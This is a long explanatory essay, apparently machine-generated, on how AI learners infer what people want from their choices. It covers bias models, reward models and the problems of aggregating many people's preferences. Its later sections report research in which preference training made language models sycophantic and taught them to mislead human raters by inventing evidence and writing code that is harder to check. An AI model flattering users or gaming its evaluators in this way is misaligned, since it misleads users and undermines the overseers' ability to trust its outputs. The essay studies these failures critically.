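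Lowering β for the suspect setting can badly mislead the learner when most of the data come from that setting. Suppose the learner has 1,000 evening choices and only 10 planned ones. With β = 1 throughout, it infers that the feed is better by 0.97. Lowering β to 0.5 for the evenings nearly doubles the estimate, to 1.87. A low β means that the woman chooses largely at random, so the learner has to infer a much stronger preference to explain why she picks the feed 73% of the time. Lowering β can account for random errors caused by distraction, but not for a phone that always pulls her toward the same choice.

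*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that platforms' behavioural data, especially in large volumes, disproportionately captures fast, emotional reactions rather than reflective ones.

A designer can express distrust better by having the learner assume that a pull of unknown size also affects the evening choices. The learner can then infer from a thousand evenings only that the feed's advantage and the pull add up to about 1. If it initially expected each to be around 0, with a standard deviation of 2, it will now estimate the feed's advantage at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A million more evenings would barely reduce that uncertainty, which is appropriate if the evening choices are unreliable.

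If the learner knows what error a person makes, it may not need to discount her choices. *Human irrationality* gives the example of someone choosing a path near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is an optimist can infer which one she prefers.

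### Writing the error into the choice model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for two errors: false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. In their model, an impatient person divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures her impatience. With *k* = 1 and one-day steps, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so she takes the $100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the $100 counts as 3.2 and the $110 counts as 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110 but changes her mind when the day comes.

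Evans and colleagues simulated people walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She hadn't foreseen that the doughnuts would tempt her when she got close. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learner calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience explains a person's route.

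In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two outings and took Beth's longer route to the café on a third. A learner that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. The learner that allowed for impatience gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, since someone who didn't much want to eat there would have had little reason to take the detour.

Evans and colleagues also showed the three outings to 50 people, and 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. They take this as support for their model, but the support is weak because their margin of error is 7 percentage points, which makes the result compatible with an even split. The result also measures whether the learner agrees with human guesses, which could be wrong.

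This method depends on the designer thinking of the right errors. Beth might have taken the longer route because she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop on that route was closed. A learner that assumed she knew would never consider this explanation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that could explain her behaviour only by impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

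### Learning the error from data

Shah and colleagues wanted a learner that could discover people's errors without being given a list of them. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, and then searched for the rewards that would lead such a planner to behave as the person did. A learner can't separate wants from errors using behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks, or that the person is close to rational.

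They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people in randomly generated grids with seven rewards or penalties. Some kinds were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. The score is the percentage of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the learner's estimates.

| How the learner treated errors | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assumed that people make none | 67% |
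| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| Learned them from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned them, starting from a nearly rational planner | 85–86% |
| Learned them together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning people's errors helped, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The network was also an imperfect planner, which lowered its scores. For a simulated person who made no errors, an exact planning program scored 98% and the networks about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's errors, but their full results are more favorable to the method. The exact program did better with all six kinds of simulated people who made no random mistakes, but it scored under 9% with two of the other six kinds and averaged only 72% overall.

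With real people, a designer would need tasks in which it is clear what they want. We could offer the woman two equally dull quizzes for the same payment, one on a phone that buzzes and one on a silent tablet. If she picks the phone 88% of the time, the buzz is worth 2. Subtracting 2 from the value her evening choices imply for the feed makes the book better by 1. But this works only if a buzz pulls her towards a quiz as strongly as it pulls her towards her feed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that people make the same errors across tasks is a strong one.

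More recent work tries to learn rules that a person could recognise as her own. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Some people care whether a patient has dependants but not how many, and some just count the features in each patient's favour. Models built from such rules predicted people's decisions at least as accurately as earlier models. We can't tell from a model's accuracy whether someone who ignores the number of dependants has thought about it or is taking a shortcut that she would regret, but if the rule is readable, we can show it to her and ask.

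### Trusting only some choices

A learner could ignore the choices that an error affects instead of modelling the error. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a version of this for economists who judge people's welfare by their choices. They distinguish the options from the *ancillary conditions* of a choice, such as when a person makes it or which option is the default. These conditions may affect what she picks, but a planner acting on her behalf shouldn't treat them as part of what she gets. Roughly, option A is better for her than option B if she never picks B when A is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If her choices between the two conflict, the theory doesn't rank them.

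Taken literally, this doesn't rank the feed and the book, because the woman sometimes picks each of them in both settings. Even if we go by what she usually picks, her choices in the evening conflict with her plans. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar case, in which some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. They write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

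Letting the woman choose which of her choices should count doesn't help. She has to do this at some time, and if she does it a day ahead, she is again choosing at a distance from the temptation. If we then ask her when to trust that choice, the same question arises about her answer, and so on without end.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Suppose a man picks X when someone describes both options aloud, and Y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by his first choice, because he probably couldn't read the written part. Similarly, if an American in London looks only to the left and steps in front of a car, that isn't evidence that she wants to be hit.

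This test is narrower than the list of misleading desires in the previous section. The woman may know what an hour with her feed is like and still want it more when her phone buzzes. To exclude her evening choices, we would need evidence that the buzz distorts what she expects from the feed. Bernheim and Rangel think there is such evidence for addictive drugs. They argue that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so we should trust the choices that addicts make away from those cues.

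Bernheim and Rangel think a planner should arguably follow people's choices simply because they are choices, not because they are evidence of something deeper. This view is closer to respecting people's authority over their own lives. But a learner that treats choices as evidence can use the same test.

### What two settings can't settle

Planned choices can mislead too. The woman may like to think of herself as a reader, and planning to read costs her nothing today. Let *d* be the feed's real advantage over the book, *c* the pull of the cue towards the feed, and *h* the pull of planning towards the book. Her choices then give two equations:

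evenings: *d* + *c* = 1

planned choices: *d* − *h* = −1

Subtracting the second from the first gives the sum of the two errors, *c* + *h* = 2. But the learner has three unknowns and only two equations.

| Assumption | Feed compared with book | Pull of the cue | Pull of planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned choices are free of error | Worse by 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Planning adds a pull of 1 towards the book | Equally good | 1 | 1 |
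| Evening choices are free of error | Better by 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows predict that she will pick the feed on 73% of evenings and in 27% of her plans, so the learner could never distinguish them by observing more choices of the same two kinds. The difference between the settings shows that something other than the feed and the book affects her choices. To find out whether the feed or the book is better, the learner has to assume something about which setting to trust.

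We could add a third setting by putting her phone in a drawer and letting her choose in the evening. If she picks the feed 27% of the time, that fits the book being better by 1, but it also fits the two being equally good if avoiding the effort of fetching the phone is worth 1 to her. Each new setting adds an unknown along with an equation, unless the learner already knows something about that setting.

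A weaker assumption can still narrow the possibilities. If the cue never pulls her towards the book and planning never pulls her towards the feed, then *d* lies between −1 and 1. This range doesn't show whether the book or the feed is better, but it rules out the estimate of 1.87 that came from lowering β.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social-media platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly finished a bowl of crisps may want it refilled or taken away. The paper models a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all.

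Their model has four quantities. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average, and the time spent on an item would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self is still interested. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is *p*, which they call moreishness. If the user visits at all, then on average

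items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second term in each formula comes from the time the user spends scrolling after the reflective self has lost interest. Here are some results with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
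| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third, although one is worth four times as much to the user. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits lengthen from two items to six while their value falls to zero, and beyond that point she stops visiting. This happens even if the platform only wants to make her happy and assumes that longer visits are better. Moreishness isn't always bad, though, since content that grips the impulsive self may also be worth more to the reflective one.

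Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. They prove that if *p* is greater than *q*, the value of a visit eventually falls as visits get longer. A platform could look for this pattern by asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths, and could also ask how long they had wanted to stay. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than records of behaviour, so surveys may be more useful for checking whether engagement is a good guide than for choosing each item.

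Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but their model doesn't show that the reflective self is right. For the feed and the book, that choice amounts to assuming that planned choices are free of error.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) instead assumes that the reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long. If this is right, a learner should trust what people open and discount how long they stay. That would be a mistake if a buzz makes the woman open her feed on impulse. The paper also studies how far ahead a user must look to steer the algorithm towards her own interests, so in its model she bears some of the burden of correcting the algorithm.

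### Asking later

*RLHS* (2025) points out that methods for training advice-giving chatbots use people's satisfaction with an answer before they can know how well it served them, which can reward a chatbot for making them expect too much. The paper proposes simulating what happens after someone acts on the advice, and asking for a rating only after the evaluator has seen the result. A man who liked a flattering answer about his business plan would see a simulated year of trading before he rated it. This supplies some of the feedback that Railton thinks desires need, but the rating can be only as reliable as the simulation. The evaluator can also be another language model, in which case no person has said whether they like the outcome.

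A later answer isn't always more reliable. When someone's preferences change, *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests judging her welfare by the earlier ones if she gave in to temptation, but by the later ones if the cause was illness or parenthood. If the woman who planned to read has since had a baby and is now too tired for a book, her plan is out of date.

People can also predict some of their own reactions well. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that users of the film site MovieLens predicted their own ratings of films they hadn't yet seen more accurately than recommender systems did. This is a good reason to ask people directly and not rely only on their past behaviour. But the study judges accuracy by the eventual rating, and earlier research it cites found that people rate the same item differently on different occasions. That research also found that showing people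 a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it, so a system should ask before it reveals its prediction.

Asking after reflection has the same weakness as asking in advance. The next morning, the woman may say she wishes she had read her book because she does wish it, or because someone who owns so many books ought to say so.

### A procedure for practitioners

Someone building an assistant for the woman could proceed as follows.

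1. Decide whether the system should predict what she will choose, find out what she wants, or estimate what is good for her. A craving is an error only for the last of these.
2. Record the setting of each choice as well as the choice. This includes the time, whether her phone had just buzzed, whether she was choosing for now or for later, and whether she had seen the system's own prediction.
3. Compare settings that differ in only one respect. If there aren't any, create one with her agreement, for example by silencing the phone for a week.
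4. Where her choices differ between settings, list the possible explanations. One of them may be that the options themselves differed, because a friend had written to her. Treat a setting as suspect only on evidence that would count whatever she was choosing, such as the result of the two quizzes.
5. Give each suspect setting a pull of unknown size, and subtract the pull if there is a separate measurement of it. Lower β only for carelessness.
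6. Fit the model again under each assumption that you would be willing to defend, including with and without the suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel recommend a check like this when people disagree about which choices are suspect. Here it gives a range for the feed's advantage from −1 to 1.
7. If the same action is best across the whole range, take it. If not, keep the range and consider asking her.

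A short calculation shows when a question is worth her time. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.4 that the book is better by 1, 0.2 that the two are equally good, and 0.4 that the feed is better by 1. Steering her towards the book would gain nothing on average. If she could tell the assistant which is better, it would steer her only when the book was better, for an average gain of 0.4 an evening. So it should ask if the question would cost her less than that. If the learner were 90% sure that the book was better by 1, and otherwise thought them equally good, it would recommend the book whatever she answered, so asking her would gain nothing. (It should still ask before it changes anything on her phone, because the phone is hers.)

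The question should separate the explanations that remain. "Do you like your feed?" won't do this, because she could say yes under all three rows of the table. The assistant should instead mention that she often plans to read and then opens the feed after a buzz, and ask whether she would like the phone to stay silent tomorrow evening. Her answer will be biased too, especially if one reply sounds more respectable, so the assistant should ask again after she has tried a few silent evenings. If she says yes one week and no the next, the assistant should leave the estimate uncertain and the phone's settings as they were.

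## Combining the desires of many people

An assistant that can't tell whether a woman would be better off scrolling her feed or reading her book could look at what thousands of other people choose. If each person's desire is weak evidence of value, thousands of desires might add up to strong evidence.

### Why more people should help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes that supports this hope. Suppose that one of two options is better, and that each of 101 people picks the better one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. On average about 61 of them pick it, and fewer than 51 do so only about 2% of the time. So the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for each person.

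The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that critics doubt whether moral and political questions have one. On the evidential reading of desire, these questions do have correct answers. On the constitutive reading, counting the people who want a park instead measures how much good the park would do, because each of them will be better off with it.

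People must also be answering the same question. If desires show only what suits the person who has them, as on Railton's theory, a vote between tea and coffee is informative only if the same drink suits everyone voting.

### What shared errors do

The 98% figure depends on people making their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

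effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's mistake is no guide to another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 5. With 1,000 people it is still about 5, because the effective number can never exceed 1/φ, which is 5 here. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.1, it is about 9. Finding raters who are less alike can therefore help more than hiring ten times as many.

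How often the majority is right depends on why people make the same errors. Suppose 101 shoppers compare pairs of products. For three-quarters of the pairs, nothing sways them, and each picks the better product 73% of the time. For the remaining quarter, they have all seen an advertisement for the worse product, and each picks the better one only 21% of the time. Each shopper is right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between shoppers is about 0.2. The majority is right about nearly all of the pairs without an advertisement and wrong about nearly all of the others, so it is right 75% of the time overall, and adding more shoppers won't improve this.

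These shoppers could share the same influences without ever having met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't remove the influences they have in common. Raters may share a culture that admires confident answers, or instructions that describe long answers as thorough. They may all get notifications from the same app. Rodemann and colleagues add that the people in such datasets have usually selected themselves, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else.

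Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared error among nine such models, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On the main test, their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, and Kohli calculates that this would have been about 94% if the models had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

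People did better in the same study. By a rough estimate, ten human labels were worth between 4 and 6 independent ones. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. The labels were also judgements about sentences, and desires may be more or less correlated than those judgements.

### Three explanations of disagreement

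When two people really do disagree about which option is better, what a learner should do depends on the reason.

| Explanation | A sign of it | What the learner should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of them is mistaken | The disagreement fades once both know the facts or have tried both options | Give more weight to the more reliable person |
| They see the same value from different positions | Their preferences would swap if they changed places | Correct for each person's position |
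| The options are not strictly ranked | A small improvement to either option settles nothing | Avoid forcing a ranking |

If someone is mistaken and people err independently, the best weight for each person's vote is the logarithm of the odds that she is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first person should therefore outvote five people like the second, but not six.

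The learner has to find out how reliable people are. Railton's conditions help, since someone who has often eaten both soups is a better guide to them than someone who has only seen the menu. Judging people by how often they agree with everyone else is riskier, because if most people share an error, those who make it get the most weight. When Kohli estimated the models' reliability from their agreement, accuracy on the main test fell from the original 72.0% to 70.7%. Even weights based on the correct answers raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Reweighting people's votes can't do much if they have all seen the same misleading advertisement.

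**If people's positions differ**, their desires may conflict even though each person is responding accurately to value. Oddie imagines an asteroid that is about to destroy one of two inhabited planets. The people on each planet want it to hit the other one. A poll would mostly show which planet has more people, and would be a poor way to find out which planet's loss would be worse for other reasons. The learner could instead ask people who live on neither planet. It could also describe the preference as a desire for one's own family to survive. Everyone on both planets has that desire, so they agree about what is good for a person to have. Similarly, a learner comparing Erin's wetlands with Tammy's takahe should ask people who have no history with either, or at least record which people do.

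If the options are not strictly ranked, neither person need be wrong, whatever their standpoint. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose a traveller prefers neither. If the two were exactly equal for her, a small drop in Lisbon's price would make her prefer Lisbon. If she still prefers neither after the drop, the cities are not equal for her, and philosophers call them *incommensurable*.

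When this traveller books Lisbon, we can't tell from her booking whether she preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then made up her mind by thinking about it. Suppose that a thousand people find the cities incommensurable, and 550 of them pick Lisbon because its photograph is sunnier. A reward model fitted to their choices will score Lisbon higher by 0.2, and a system trained to maximise that score may recommend Lisbon to everyone.

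Wang suggests using several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently, and treating an option as better only if every model scores it higher. Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 6. A model that gives cost 60% of the weight scores Lisbon higher, by 5.2 to 4.8. One that gives it 40% scores Barcelona higher by the same margin, so the system treats the choice as hard. If Lisbon's cost score rises to 6.3, the models still rank the cities differently, and the choice should stay hard after such a small improvement. If it rises to 8, both models rank Lisbon first.

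Wang has not tested this proposal. A designer would still have to decide which weights are reasonable and what the system should do when its models disagree. A travel assistant can show both cities, but a driverless car can't ask its passenger to make every hard choice.

We could instead let people answer "neither is better, and they aren't equal", but Wang doubts that most respondents could distinguish this from being unsure. Some philosophers think there is no difference, because a hard choice is just one where we don't know which option is better. If they are right, a learner should keep looking for evidence about which of Lisbon and Barcelona is better.

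### What a reward model does with mixed raters

Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons don't usually ask why people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how this disagreement affects the fitted model. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave each answer.

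They proved that, given enough data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, the model ranks options by how often each beats the others on average. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 5, and everyone reports their preference without error. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. But the average favours B:

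0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

If the 40% had preferred B by only 1, the average would have favoured A by 0.2, but the comparisons would have been the same, so the learner can't work out which case it is in by collecting more of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but may stop poorer students from finding out how they could afford college.

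Random errors can help, because people with weak preferences make more of them. If everyone in the example follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, A wins only 44% of comparisons, so the model ranks B higher. But this does not always work. If the majority preferred A by 3, A would win 57% of comparisons and rank higher, even though the average would still favour B by 0.2.

The combined ranking of A and B can also depend on a third option, C. Suppose again that nobody makes errors, that everyone prefers B to C, and that the 40% who like B best also prefer C to A.

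| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average, so the reward model ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults that preference learning inherits from the Borda count. If the majority falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. A rater who knows how developers will use her answers therefore has a reason to misreport her desires, which makes her answers worse evidence.

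The developer's choice of comparisons matters too. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), two equally large groups rate three answers.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, training ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the data is unlimited.

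Another voting rule would have other faults. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that there is no perfect way to combine preferences. The comparison with voting is also inexact, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce more answers than anyone could list.

### Is a stronger desire better evidence?

The average depends on how strongly people desire things, and strength of desire may or may not be evidence of value, so the average may not always be the right choice for a learner.

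Oddie and Railton both give some reason to think that the strength of a desire is evidence of value. Oddie holds that wanting something more means that it seems better. Railton holds that the strength of a desire matches how much good the person expects, and that experience corrects this expectation. For example, poorer students want more strongly to hear about a grant because more depends on it for them.

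The strength of a desire is evidence of value only if people tend to want good things more strongly than bad ones, and a craving can be strong whether or not its object is good. On Oddie's account, strength also reflects how close something is to a person, so Erin's passion for the wetlands is partly due to her childhood. People who have adapted to deprivation may have only a weak desire for things that would do them a lot of good.

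The strength of people's desires is also hard to measure. In the Boltzmann model, a careful rater with β = 5 who prefers B by 1 chooses B as often as a rater with β = 1 who prefers it by 5. If we assume β is 1 for everyone, we will estimate the careful rater's preference to be five times stronger than it is. Asking how much people would pay doesn't solve the problem, because a poor student may offer less for information about a grant than a rich student would pay to avoid it, even if the poor student's desire is stronger.

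Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than the average does. This is bad for the students who need the grant, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If 1% of people favour something with a strength of 200 units and the other 99% oppose it with a strength of 2, averaging gives the 1% what they want. A learner needs evidence besides the strength of desires, such as what the students can afford, to distinguish the students from fanatics.

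Even if the learner measured everyone's benefits correctly, averaging them would involve a moral judgement. The grant information is good for some students and a nuisance to others, and neither group is mistaken. Averaging their preferences weighs one group's benefit against the other's inconvenience, and evidence about what is good for each student doesn't settle whether that trade-off is fair.

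### Keeping differences visible

Several recent methods try to preserve information about how people differ. The simplest is to record which answers came from the same person. Suppose half of a group ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each option wins half of its comparisons with each other option, just as it would if everyone answered at random. But full rankings would show that everybody puts B in the middle. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that when developers don't observe how raters differ, they need preferences among three options rather than two.

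Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons how options rank by average reward across people. Collecting a second comparison from each person allows a partial correction, because it shows how much people vary. They conclude that learning the best policy exactly while still using the data efficiently would require developers to train separate reward models for different people, which takes more resources.

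Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and they did not tell the model which standard each rater had used. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers used only the helpfulness data, and 77% when they used only the harmlessness data. With both, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that the combined data mixed two standards.

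They then used the low end of each range as the score, so that an answer scored well only if it did well by both standards. They tested this on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, and the best cautious model did so 13% of the time. The cautious model was slightly less accurate about helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68%. Caution makes sense when one of the standards is avoiding harm, but it would make less sense for the Pell Grant, where users also disagree and a cautious chatbot might say nothing. A wide range shows that something divides the raters, but the developer still has to find out what.

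*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives. The method looks for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no group could do better without another doing worse. This rules out policies that are needlessly bad for someone, but it can leave very unequal ones. A chatbot that never mentions the grant is Pareto-optimal if mentioning it would annoy the richer students even slightly. Someone has to choose among the remaining policies, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate norms for this choice instead of pooling their preferences.

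## When the learner changes the desires it learns from

The methods for combining desires assume that people would have wanted the same things if the learner had never existed. This assumption is often false when the learner is a chatbot that people consult every day. If the chatbot praises a film and its users then want to see it, their desire may be evidence of the chatbot's influence rather than the film's quality.

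Under the figures used earlier, people want a good option with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so one person's desire doubles the odds that the option is good. Now suppose a recommender persuades nine people in ten to want whatever it recommends, and the rest decide for themselves. People will want a recommended option with probability 0.98 if it is good and 0.94 if it is bad. If ten people in a row want it, a learner that starts at even odds and ignores its own influence will assign a 99.9% probability to the option being good. The correct probability is 60%, since all ten would also want a bad option more than half the time. A refusal is as informative as before, because only people who decide for themselves refuse.

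A learner can make its evidence misleading by winning approval it doesn't deserve. Suppose a man wants an honest opinion of his business plan and accepts flattery because he mistakes it for honesty. He still wants honesty, so a learner that infers a desire for flattery has misread his choice. A learner can also change what people want. After a year of flattery, the man may no longer want honest criticism. His choices would then reflect his desires accurately, but his desires would have become a worse guide to what is good for him.

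### Approval without merit

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found this behaviour in five AI assistants and traced part of it to the comparisons used in training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and the reward models fitted to their choices sometimes scored it higher.

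*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model's answers harder to judge. In one task, a small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. In another task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers could independently tell which answers and programs were correct.

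| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions; answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions; answers like those that earlier raters accepted on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
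| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. In the second, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

Suppose that raters approve 80% of correct answers, a figure invented for illustration. In the second case, learning that raters approved an answer would multiply the odds that it is correct by 0.80/0.41, or about 2, before training, but by only 1.2 afterwards. Even if raters approved every correct answer after training, the multiplier would rise only to 1.5.

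The trained models defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for. Nobody intended this. The reward for programs, for example, imitated the raters' habit of running a couple of simple tests. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems because the models were small and the raters were in a hurry, though people who use chatbots are often in a hurry too.

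In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went by the users' reaction, and the testers turned out to be right. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

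Flattery can also change how people want to treat each other. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic advice made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated it as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

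### How users rated real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations and rate the "disempowerment potential" of each, meaning how far it could lead the user to believe something false or to hand over a moral judgement or an important personal decision.

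Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. These rates are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

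The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it, gave lower ratings than average. Users who had come to believe something false gave higher ones. The low ratings are partly due to the selection method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to find those cases. Still, the difference makes sense, since someone who believes a falsehood doesn't know he has anything to complain about.

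The high ratings don't show that users would have liked a more careful answer less. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different one. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a lasting desire to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings would reflect quite accurately what users want.

Developers don't have to train directly on such ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large batches. The share of disempowering answers among those picked didn't change much as the batches grew. The reward model didn't favour these answers the way users seemed to, but training on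 its scores wouldn't have got rid of them either.

In the conversations about moral judgements, users nearly always asked for Claude's verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom disagreed with it. A woman might ask a chatbot whether her partner is toxic, accept its answer that he is, and then say she wants to leave him. A learner that took her desire as new evidence that she should leave would count the chatbot's opinion twice.

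### Whose preferences should count?

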